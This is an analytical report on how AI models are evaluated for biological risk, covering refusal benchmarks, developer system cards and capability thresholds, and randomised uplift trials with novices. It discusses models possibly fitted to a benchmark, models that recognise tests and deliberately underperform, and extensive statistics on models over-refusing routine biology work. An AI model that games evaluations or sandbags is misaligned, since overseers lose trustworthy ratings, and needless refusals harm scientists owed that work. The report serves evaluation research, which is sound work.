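The permissive agent would score within three points of Grok under a weighted sum, despite missing 87% of the hazards, but far below it under a harmonic mean. xAI's published average of 62.1% fits the harmonic mean better. Grok's results varied between agent programs, so averaging the separate scores would give slightly less than 62.3% with a harmonic mean but still 62.4% with a weighted sum.

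Like Youden's J, both formulas weight the two kinds of error roughly equally. That weighting suits xAI, which considers the risk from excessive refusals "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A developer that worried much more about misuse might prefer the strictest Opus combination, which refused 62% of the hazardous tasks in the original test.

### Better judgement or a better fit to the test

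Grok may have become better at analysing biology, or only at this benchmark. LatchBio restricts access to the full set of tasks, but it had to send them to Grok to test the earlier versions. xAI could have kept the tasks and trained on them if LatchBio used xAI's ordinary service and had no agreement forbidding this. There is no evidence that xAI did so.

A developer could also fit its model to the test without seeing the tasks, because the published paper explains that the hazards are hidden in attached data. Training a model to distrust unlabelled files would probably raise its score, even if it became no better at recognising dangerous proteins.

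Such training can still be useful, because a real attacker might hide a hazard in the same way. But the score would then overstate how well the model handles methods of concealment it wasn't trained on.

LatchBio has some evidence of better judgement. In the runs it describes, Grok's reasoning referred to specific conflicts between the request and the data. LatchBio also found no mistaken refusals on its other biology benchmarks, which suggests that Grok had not begun refusing biology requests indiscriminately. But LatchBio chose which runs to describe, and a simple rule, such as helping to neutralise toxins but refusing to redesign them, could explain some of them. A model that had learned this rule would pass many tasks without understanding much about either kind of work. It would also refuse to help scientists who redesign toxins to make medicines, which may be one reason why Grok failed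 to complete 35% of the routine tasks.

A similar episode involving OpenAI looks more like a targeted repair. On 30 October SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on the then-unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra. With the provider filters switched off, an early version had rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them all along. OpenAI was right to fix the reported fault, but refusing the same requests on a re-test is weak evidence about how the model handles different ones.

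### A test that could tell them apart

The best way to find out what happened with Grok would be to write new hazardous tasks that xAI has never received, and give both the old and new tasks to the earlier and later versions of the model. These invented refusal rates show what the results might look like:

| | Original hazardous tasks | New hazardous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 25% | 25% |
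| Later version, if its judgement improved | 59% | 57% |
| Later version, if it fits the test | 59% | 30% |

Testers would need the earlier version of the model because the new tasks might be easier or harder than the originals. xAI would probably have to supply it, since developers can replace a closed model without keeping the old one available. Estimating a rate near 59% to within 10 percentage points would take about 93 new tasks, twice as many as in the original hazardous set.

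The new tasks should hide hazards in ways the original ones did not. The testers should also add routine tasks that look suspicious for innocent reasons. For example, a company might remove the names from its protein files to protect a trade secret. A model that had learned only to distrust unlabelled files would refuse these tasks too, whereas one with better judgement would identify the protein and help.

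Results from another organisation's benchmark would also be useful if they covered both versions. SecureBio's autumn tests of Grok 4.7 do not help, because they covered a later model and the change they recorded came from provider filters.

### LatchBio's commercial interests

LatchBio could run the new test itself, but it has a commercial interest in the results. It acquired TwentyTwo to form Latch Biosecurity, and two people who joined from TwentyTwo, Harmon Bhasin and Evan Seeyave, are among the benchmark's authors. In *Scaling AI in Biology Responsibly*, Latch Biosecurity offers AI developers benchmarks, red-teaming and audits of models before release, so the companies LatchBio ranks are also its potential customers. Neither LatchBio's announcement nor xAI's states whether xAI paid for the re-test.

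LatchBio also builds AI agents that analyse experimental data for scientists, according to the programme note for *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* (2026), a conference talk by its co-founder Workman. These agents are more useful when the underlying models refuse routine work less often. But LatchBio also has a reason to show that hidden hazards are a serious problem, because its audits are meant to find them.

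These interests make it more important that outsiders can check the claimed improvement. They do not show that LatchBio favoured Grok, and a company that sells audits also needs a reputation for honest results. LatchBio could publish the earlier versions' scores, the date of each test and a general description of any feedback it gave xAI without releasing any hazardous tasks.

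## What developers publish about their own models

LatchBio hopes to sell services to the companies whose models it ranks. Those companies also test their own models and publish two kinds of document about them. A safety framework is a standing policy on which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A system card, or model card, accompanies a release and describes how that model performed. Anthropic observed in 2025 that every frontier developer's framework mentions biological risk, but the companies define dangerous ability differently.

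### Capability thresholds and ratings

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. Developers rate a model by what it could do if those safeguards failed, so the rating describes the underlying model, not the product customers use.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. A model would reach CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a new weapon, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It gave the same ratings to Opus 5 in July, in that model's *System Card* (2026), and to Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

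Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams used the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how original an idea was.

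Mowshowitz agreed with the rating but asked what result would have changed it. The question is fair because the time savings point towards the threshold and the feasibility scores point away from it. Without a stated cut-off, readers can judge whether Anthropic's reasons are sensible, but not whether it followed a rule. The review of Mythos 5.1 raises a related problem, that the rating depends heavily on exercises with human experts. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat an exercise that needs dozens of specialists, and the newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

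Anthropic can also change the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to company policy since the previous risk report. Two models that both fall short of CB-2 may therefore have been assessed against different standards.

OpenAI rated GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 High, a level that concerns help for novices. The next level up is Critical, and OpenAI (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it in cybersecurity.

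*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, last updated in April 2026, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about ten pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They include an assessment against the critical levels, a section on independent external testing, and another on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. The last section matters because a model that hid its abilities could be rated below a threshold it had crossed.

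xAI placed Grok 4.6 below its own thresholds in August. It judged that the model would give limited practical help to "an already-trained actor", which is a different person from OpenAI's novice or the expert team in Anthropic's CB-2. With production safeguards off, xAI measured 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The exam's authors, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists with 43.8%. If xAI scored the exam in the same way, Grok 4.6 is far above a level that already beat most experts. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High as a precaution, while xAI rated a model with this score as below threshold. The difference may come from the companies' rules more than from their models.

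### What a rating triggers

Even within one company, models with the same rating can have different safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable, with strong biology filters, to everyone, and offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. It keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Opus 5 has the same CB-1 rating as Fable 5, yet it answers in Fable's place when Fable's filters block a biology question.

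*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers make many of these decisions before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. It proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model removes. These levels would give readers more information than a yes or no, but developers would have to publish more about the obstacles, which could help an attacker.

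Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon include training, filters that run during use, account enforcement and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. xAI trains Grok to refuse and adds filters on "some deployment surfaces", so Grok 4.6 may have these filters in one product but not in another.

### Refusal scores for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI publishes a refusal score for dangerous biology requests. The score for Grok 4.5 first appeared in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, and the card for Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August.

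| What xAI measured | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology requests refused | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests refused | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Highest-severity dual-use biology requests refused | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| Correct responses on a virology set that mixes requests to refuse and requests to answer | 44.1% | 47.8% |

xAI does not give the number of prompts behind the first row, so the high scores are not enough to show that the problem is solved. A score of 97.9% could mean one miss in 48 prompts or 21 in 1,000. With 48 prompts, the improvement to 100% could come from a single reply, and the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 prompts, the upper limit would be about 0.3%. On LatchBio's harder tasks, which hid the hazard in data files, the refusal rate was later 59.2%.

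xAI describes the dual-use requests as non-malicious but potentially useful for harmful work, so some of the rise in refusals from 83.3% to 90.7% may come from refusing more honest scientists. Both percentages would fit a set as small as 54 requests, in which case the rise would be four extra refusals.

The virology score in the last row combines both kinds of error, so readers cannot tell from a higher score whether a model refused more dangerous questions or answered more harmless ones.

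xAI's main biology set also contains harmless requests, which the company included to guard against over-refusal. It gives no score for them in either card. On hacking, by contrast, it published both rates: Grok 4.6 helped with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Since xAI considers the two risks equally serious in biology, the missing figure is an important gap. The company partly filled it in September by publishing LatchBio's finding that Grok 4.6 completed 64.8% of routine tasks.

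### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about over-refusal

OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that GPT-6 Astra reduced both kinds of error. The company drew the harmful requests it tested from real use and human red-teaming, so they are more realistic than invented prompts. But the claim covers many subjects, including fraud and violent attacks. Better handling of those could raise the overall result even if Astra had become worse on biology requests.

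Anthropic's August update cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85%. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) described the change as a step to curb false positives. Without the starting rate, biologists cannot tell from that figure how often the filters still block legitimate work.

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring how much the filters reduce performance, because both use the same underlying model. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes gaps like this one to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The benchmark covers science in general, so the loss on biology tasks could be larger than 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic gives a protein design score of 85.1% for Mythos but none for Fable, so a biologist choosing between them lacks the most relevant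 comparison.

### What a reader can check

BioTIER, an outside benchmark, illustrates what a developer could disclose without releasing dangerous prompts. This table compares it with xAI's main biology refusal test.

| | xAI's test of Grok 4.6 | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts that call for a refusal** | Number not given | 398 |
| **Harmless prompts** | Included, number not given | 144 |
| **Who wrote them** | xAI, partly by hand and partly with software | 15 specialists |
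| **Runs per prompt** | Not given | 10 |
| **Filters** | On for Grok 4.5, and presumably for Grok 4.6 | Those active at the developer interface |
| **Refusals of harmless prompts** | Not given | Given for each model |

xAI renamed its measure from refusal "accuracy" to refusal "recall" between model cards, though the score for Grok 4.5 stayed at 97.9%. "Recall" is clearer because the measure covers only how many dangerous requests the model refused. Accuracy normally includes harmless requests too, so someone who saw only the July table might have assumed that the score covered over-refusal.

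Readers also need to know which version of a card they have. xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card five days after publication and corrected several results, including the one on hacking. OpenAI added a note to the GPT-6 Astra card in September because it had updated some of its alignment tests. Both companies published change logs, so readers can see that a figure changed.

Outside testers can fill in some missing details, but only for the subjects they test. xAI gave outside evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6, and they confirmed its results on hacking. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran the radiological and nuclear refusal test. Neither evaluation checked the 100% score for biology. OpenAI's arrangement with SecureBio is more informative because SecureBio publishes its own reports on OpenAI's models and specifies whether the filters were on.

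Other outsiders examine the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Reviewers working this way can notice a missing denominator but can't detect a wrong result.

### Dario Amodei's statement about DeepSeek

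Developers sometimes report findings about a rival's model without publishing a document. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested for biological weapons risks. The test checked whether models would produce information that people could not easily find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said the DeepSeek model had no blocks against producing it, but he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet.

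Amodei did not name the model or give its score, the number of prompts or the models it was compared with. TechCrunch, a technology news site, asked Anthropic and DeepSeek for comment, and neither replied immediately. Amodei also had an interest in the result, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had argued the month before for strong limits on exports of AI chips to China.

DeepSeek published little that could have answered Amodei. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what developers had disclosed about dangerous abilities. For biology and chemistry, it listed more than ten evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, spread over 16 pages, and "None" for DeepSeek-R1. That September, in a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek described R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to an older version of GPT-4o, and higher with its risk-control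 system. The assessment covered safety in general and did not respond to Amodei.

Later benchmarks partly support his remark, since DeepSeek models refused very few biology requests in both RefusalBench and BioTIER, though Mistral's models refused almost as few. Those tests also used later models or different questions, so they cannot confirm that DeepSeek's model was the worst in early 2025. His remark is poor evidence for ranking DeepSeek's current models.

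### The case for developer testing and its limits

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. They can switch filters off to learn what a model knows, then switch them on to see what customers would receive. They can use prompts too hazardous to share with another organisation. They can also test a model before anyone could misuse it and fix faults before release, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's preliminary findings. A public benchmark run after release would find such faults only once customers were using the model.

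These tests are unreliable for comparing models because each developer chooses its own prompts, grader and headline measure. A 100% from xAI and a 95% from a rival would not show that Grok was safer. These choices can also favour the company without any dishonesty. A team that trains a model to refuse certain requests will naturally write tests that resemble them, and the model will do better on those tests than on requests the team didn't anticipate.

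A company that rates its model above a threshold may have to delay it, restrict it or pay for more safeguards, while one that reports a high rate of over-refusal may lose scientific customers. These financial incentives do not make the published figures false, but they are a reason to give more weight to results that a company would have preferred not to report. In the Grok 4.6 card, for example, xAI disclosed that compliance with harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, had risen from 1.5% to 3.9%. Anthropic's admission that its CB-2 judgement had become much less clear is similarly credible, because a firmer statement would have served the company better.

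## Controlled trials of whether chatbot answers help people do the work

Refusal benchmarks and developers' own tests record which requests a chatbot answers, but answering a request doesn't necessarily cause harm, because the answer may be wrong, unusable or easy to find with a search engine. An uplift trial accounts for all three possibilities together by comparing the results of people given a chatbot with those of people who have only the internet.

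### How an uplift trial works

Researchers assign participants to the two groups at random. If people chose for themselves, the keenest might pick the chatbot, and their success would look like its effect. The comparison group has ordinary internet access because that is what most people would use without a chatbot. The people who score the work do not know which group produced it, so their expectations cannot influence the scores. Uplift is then

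*U = p(chatbot) − p(internet)*

where *p* is the share of each group that succeeds. Some researchers report a ratio instead. *U* can also be negative, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### From a classroom exercise to planning trials

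*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students who were not scientists investigated whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens, outlined how someone might produce them and pointed to further sources of help. Kevin Esvelt, who later supplied most of the Times transcripts, co-wrote the paper.

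Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. Their exercise cannot support such a strong claim. No group of students tried the same task with only a search engine, so nobody knows how much the chatbots added. The students also did no laboratory work to test the advice.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial by the research organisation RAND. The researchers randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial was likely to detect only a very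 large effect. The models also dated from summer 2023.

Amazon has since run a much larger planning trial, which Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The trial had 527 participants across four kinds of weapon, including 139 in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one college biology course but had not finished a biology degree. Some planned with an unreleased model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help.

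For both new and revised plans, Amazon counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. No biology score met that standard, though smaller improvements could have gone uncounted. Graders judged that 19% of the biology cases they assessed contained expert-level instruction or better, so good instruction did not reliably produce better plans. Amazon had an interest in a reassuring result, but it also reported material uplift for radiological weapons and changed the model before releasing it more widely.

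### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A plan that convinces an expert can still fail in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main methods. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

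The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and read online forums but not post in them. Its computers blocked AI tools. The chatbot group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the providers' safety filters switched off, so the trial did not measure the help an ordinary customer would get. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before an independent statistician assigned them to groups.

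Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who scored their samples did not. Active Site also registered its main measure in advance, so it could not switch afterwards to one with a more striking result.

The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues publish differences and ratios for every task, from which most of these counts follow:

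| Task | Internet group (76) | Chatbot group (77) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5 (6.6%)** | **4 (5.2%)** |

The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Its advantage was clearest in growing cells, where it succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the chatbot group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at that task (P = 0.025). This is one favourable result among several comparisons, so it could still be due to chance.

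Participants with chatbots also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps within a task depend on one another. If chatbots only encouraged more people to start, the chatbot group would probably still be ahead at most of the later steps.

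After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a 26% reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to complete the core tasks. Only nine people in the trial did, so it had little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If chatbots had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. The chance would have been 73% for a rise to about 17%.

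The result is therefore good evidence against the large effect Active Site had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect a doubling four times out of five.

Even so, the result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict it. Their median forecast for the chatbot group was 27%, about five times the actual rate. The 17 virologists among them were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision is reasonable after a trial in which so few participants finished the work.

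### Much larger gains on computer-based tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a very different result when novices worked only on computers. Fifty-seven people attempted eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Access to chatbots raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with chatbots as without.

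One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. The 94% is not the share of questions o3 answered correctly. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, each question has four to ten statements, and a correct answer must select exactly the true ones. With five statements, a random guess would be right about once in 32 tries, which helps explain why even experts score low.

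| Virology Capabilities Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with chatbots | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's o3 alone, in 2025 | 43.8% |

Novices with chatbots beat the experts but scored well below o3 alone. On most of the other sets, too, the best model did better by itself than novices did with its help. The novices apparently lost some of the benefit by doubting good answers or asking poor questions.

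The trial has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and they alternated between working with and without chatbots in a fixed order, not a random one. On a long virology design problem, the chatbot group scored slightly lower than the internet group (53% against 58%). The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, which may have removed the main advantage of using a chatbot, which is that it helps find the right information.

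Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the chatbots' safeguards on. Of the participants with chatbots, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues infer from this that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That inference is too strong because, as Reflection AI explains, the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a chatbot would have had little reason to refuse its questions. The models were also from 2025, before several developers tightened their refusals.

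### Was the obstacle practical skill or bad advice?

Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so their age cannot explain why novices gained much more on computer tasks than in the laboratory. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which text conveys poorly. Some participant reports fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots became less confident that the tools were helping, while people without them became more confident that chatbots would have helped.

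The results for individual tasks fit that explanation less well. Experts had expected beginners to struggle with growing cells because it takes careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people managed to assemble DNA, which also required working out the right sequences and materials beforehand. The chatbots often got these wrong. People with chatbots submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

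That mattered for the main result because nobody could complete the core tasks without assembling DNA. Even if chatbots had helped everyone in the chatbot group succeed at the other two tasks, only 16% of the group could have finished all three.

SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the chatbots. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Lack of practical skill was therefore not the only barrier. Incorrect advice was another, and better models may already have reduced it. How much this would help novices is uncertain, because grading advice on paper doesn't show how well they can use it. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of the chatbot group to finish if Active Site repeated the trial with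 2026 models, though their earlier forecasts had been poor.

### Trained people and current models

The laboratory trial shows even less about people who already have training. They can recognise bad advice and ask more precise questions, and they can carry out the work. They also have less need of help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about states and similarly well-equipped groups, which may gain less in relative terms although even a modest improvement could matter more. In this invented example, the smaller ratio goes with the larger increase in successes:

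| | Success without a chatbot | Success with a chatbot | Ratio | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 2% | 2.0 | 1 percentage point |
| Trained biologists | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 10 percentage points |

No published trial appears to have compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without a chatbot. The time savings reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 are estimates by participants and graders, not measurements against people who lacked the model. The claim that chatbots greatly help trained biologists is therefore plausible but untested, and the novice trial is no reason to dismiss it.

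The trials also bear on how much refusals can achieve, because a refusal takes away only the help an answer would have given. The novices in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks no more often with chatbots whose filters were off, so blocking their questions would probably have prevented few completions. Refusals could matter much more for a trained person using a newer model, if they could not get an equally good answer elsewhere.

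Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, argues in an article for the research organisation METR (2026) that researchers should start designing trials of expert teams now. Such trials will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define, and they would need closer oversight. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months to check whether cheaper benchmarks still predict what people can do with the models.

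## Why public comparisons of the same models disagree

Trials with human participants take months, so most public comparisons of chatbots rely on benchmarks that count refusals. RefusalBench, BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal appeared between May and July 2026 and tested several of the same models, but they give very different results for some of them.

### The same models on three benchmarks

This table compares RefusalBench's benign and dual-use requests with the questions that BioTIER's experts thought a public chatbot should answer ("permitted") or refuse ("restricted"). The BioTIER figures come from each model's first run.

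| | Benign requests refused (RefusalBench) | Permitted questions refused (BioTIER) | Dual-use requests refused (RefusalBench) | Restricted questions refused (BioTIER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less | 95.3% | under 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less | 87.7% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | about 2% or less | 17.0% | 45.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2–5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
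| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 100% | 96.4% |

Kimi K2.6 has the largest gap. It refused 94.6% of all RefusalBench prompts, more than any other model, but Marshall and colleagues' breakdown of the BioTIER results by theme implies that it refused only about 74 of the 398 restricted questions in at least seven of ten runs. Reflection AI later ran BioTIER with different judges and also found that Kimi K2.6 refused few restricted questions (35.9% at most) and answered nearly all the permitted ones. The low BioTIER figure is therefore unlikely to result from a fault in one team's run.

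Wintermute and colleagues provide a third pair of results for GPT-5.5, which refused 44% of routine tasks and 13% of hidden hazards. The model looks strict with legitimate work on two of the benchmarks and very permissive on the other. Across the three, it refused between 13% and 88% of the requests that each benchmark's main score treats as deserving a refusal.

The results agree better on which models are strict. RefusalBench and BioTIER have ten models in common. Apart from Kimi, these models rank in nearly the same order on dual-use requests and on restricted questions, with the Claude models the strictest and Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B the least strict.

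Scores that combine both kinds of error agree less well. Marshall and colleagues do not report Youden's J, but it can be calculated from their rates. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.955 − 0.213 = 0.74 on BioTIER, against 0.23 on RefusalBench. GPT-5.5 scores about 0.66 on BioTIER and 0.30 on RefusalBench. Grok 4.20 scores between 0.75 and 0.79 on both. Grok therefore appears far better than Opus 4.7 at telling safe requests from risky ones on RefusalBench, but the two are nearly level on BioTIER.

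### How the tests differed

The three teams made different choices about almost every part of the test, and some of their papers leave those choices out.

| | RefusalBench | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access path** | Anthropic's interface, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock | Developer interfaces; hosts of open-weight models not named | Agent software on LatchBio's platform |
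| **System prompt** | One neutral instruction | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Request** | Protein-design task | Written question | Multi-step task, usually with data files |
| **Reasoning setting** | Not stated | Highest available to the public, or a generous allowance | Not stated |
| **Test date** | May 2026 | Exact day for each model | Not stated |

The service used to access a model can greatly affect its results. Amazon Bedrock, for example, blocked every protein-engineering prompt in tests of Claude. But this explains little of the difference between RefusalBench and BioTIER for Claude, because both teams recorded blocks by Anthropic's filters and found that the newest Claude models refused more than 94% of the requests meant to be refused.

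Differences between hosts could plausibly explain the disagreement over Kimi, because each host can add its own filters, but this is untested. If RefusalBench's requests went to a host with a strict biology filter and BioTIER's did not, the same weights could produce both results. Neither paper names the company that ran Kimi K2.6. Agarwal's audit of a later model, Kimi K3, found different behaviour on two hosts, although several settings had changed at once.

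**System prompt.** Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a helpful computational biology research assistant and should answer as completely as possible. They considered giving no system prompt, but in pilot runs this made models differ more on benign prompts. They later tested five models without one:

| Requests refused | Neutral prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 94.4% |
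| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The missing system prompt is a weak explanation for the disagreement. The largest change found when testing its effect was 15 percentage points, and a change of judges may account for part of that, while Kimi K2.6's results differ by more than 60 points. However, nobody has tested the effect on Kimi, GPT-5.5, Gemini or Grok.

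RefusalBench consists of requests for a method to design or analyse a protein, while BioTIER's permitted questions are usually shorter and more conceptual. A filter aimed at practical work could therefore block RefusalBench requests but allow BioTIER's permitted questions.

GPT-5.5's results support this explanation. It refused more than 40% of the legitimate work on both benchmarks with practical tasks, but almost none of the permitted questions on the benchmark without them. On BioSecBench-Refusal, OpenAI's filter produced nearly all of those refusals. The subject alone cannot explain the refusals, because BioTIER's permitted set includes six questions on protein engineering and GPT-5.5 refused at most about three permitted questions in total. Kimi K2.6 fits the same pattern on two benchmarks, but there is no third result because Wintermute and colleagues did not test it.

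The severity of the requests may also matter, at least for Gemini. It refused 17.0% of RefusalBench's dual-use requests and 96.0% of the 15 openly harmful ones. BioTIER's restricted set contains both subtle and blatant questions, so we would expect a refusal rate between those two figures, and Gemini's was 45.5%. This explanation doesn't work for GPT-5.5 and Kimi, which refused a smaller share of BioTIER's restricted questions than of either set in RefusalBench.

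**Reasoning settings.** Marshall and colleagues used the highest reasoning setting available to the public. RefusalBench's paper gives the temperature, which controls how much replies vary, but not the reasoning setting. The reasoning setting may matter, since one Grok model in Cisco's red-team test resisted attacks much better with reasoning on. But Cisco tested models without the filters that finished products add, and a filter that blocks a request before the model starts reasoning would give the same result at any setting. No published test compares Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.5 at two settings on the same biology prompts, so the effect on these gaps is a guess.

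Different rules for partial answers could explain much of the gap between Gemini's refusal rates, which are 17.0% on RefusalBench and about 45% on BioTIER. RefusalBench's judges classed 64.3% of Gemini's dual-use replies as partial, which does not count as refusal. BioTIER counts a partial answer as a refusal if it offers only generic or related information. If 44% of Gemini's partial answers on RefusalBench were of that kind, counting them as refusals would raise its rate there to about 45%. Regrading the stored replies under BioTIER's rule would test this.

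The same rules cannot explain the other two gaps, because only 0.9% of Kimi's dual-use replies and 6.8% of GPT-5.5's were partial answers. Reclassifying all of them would barely change either model's rate.

### Blank replies

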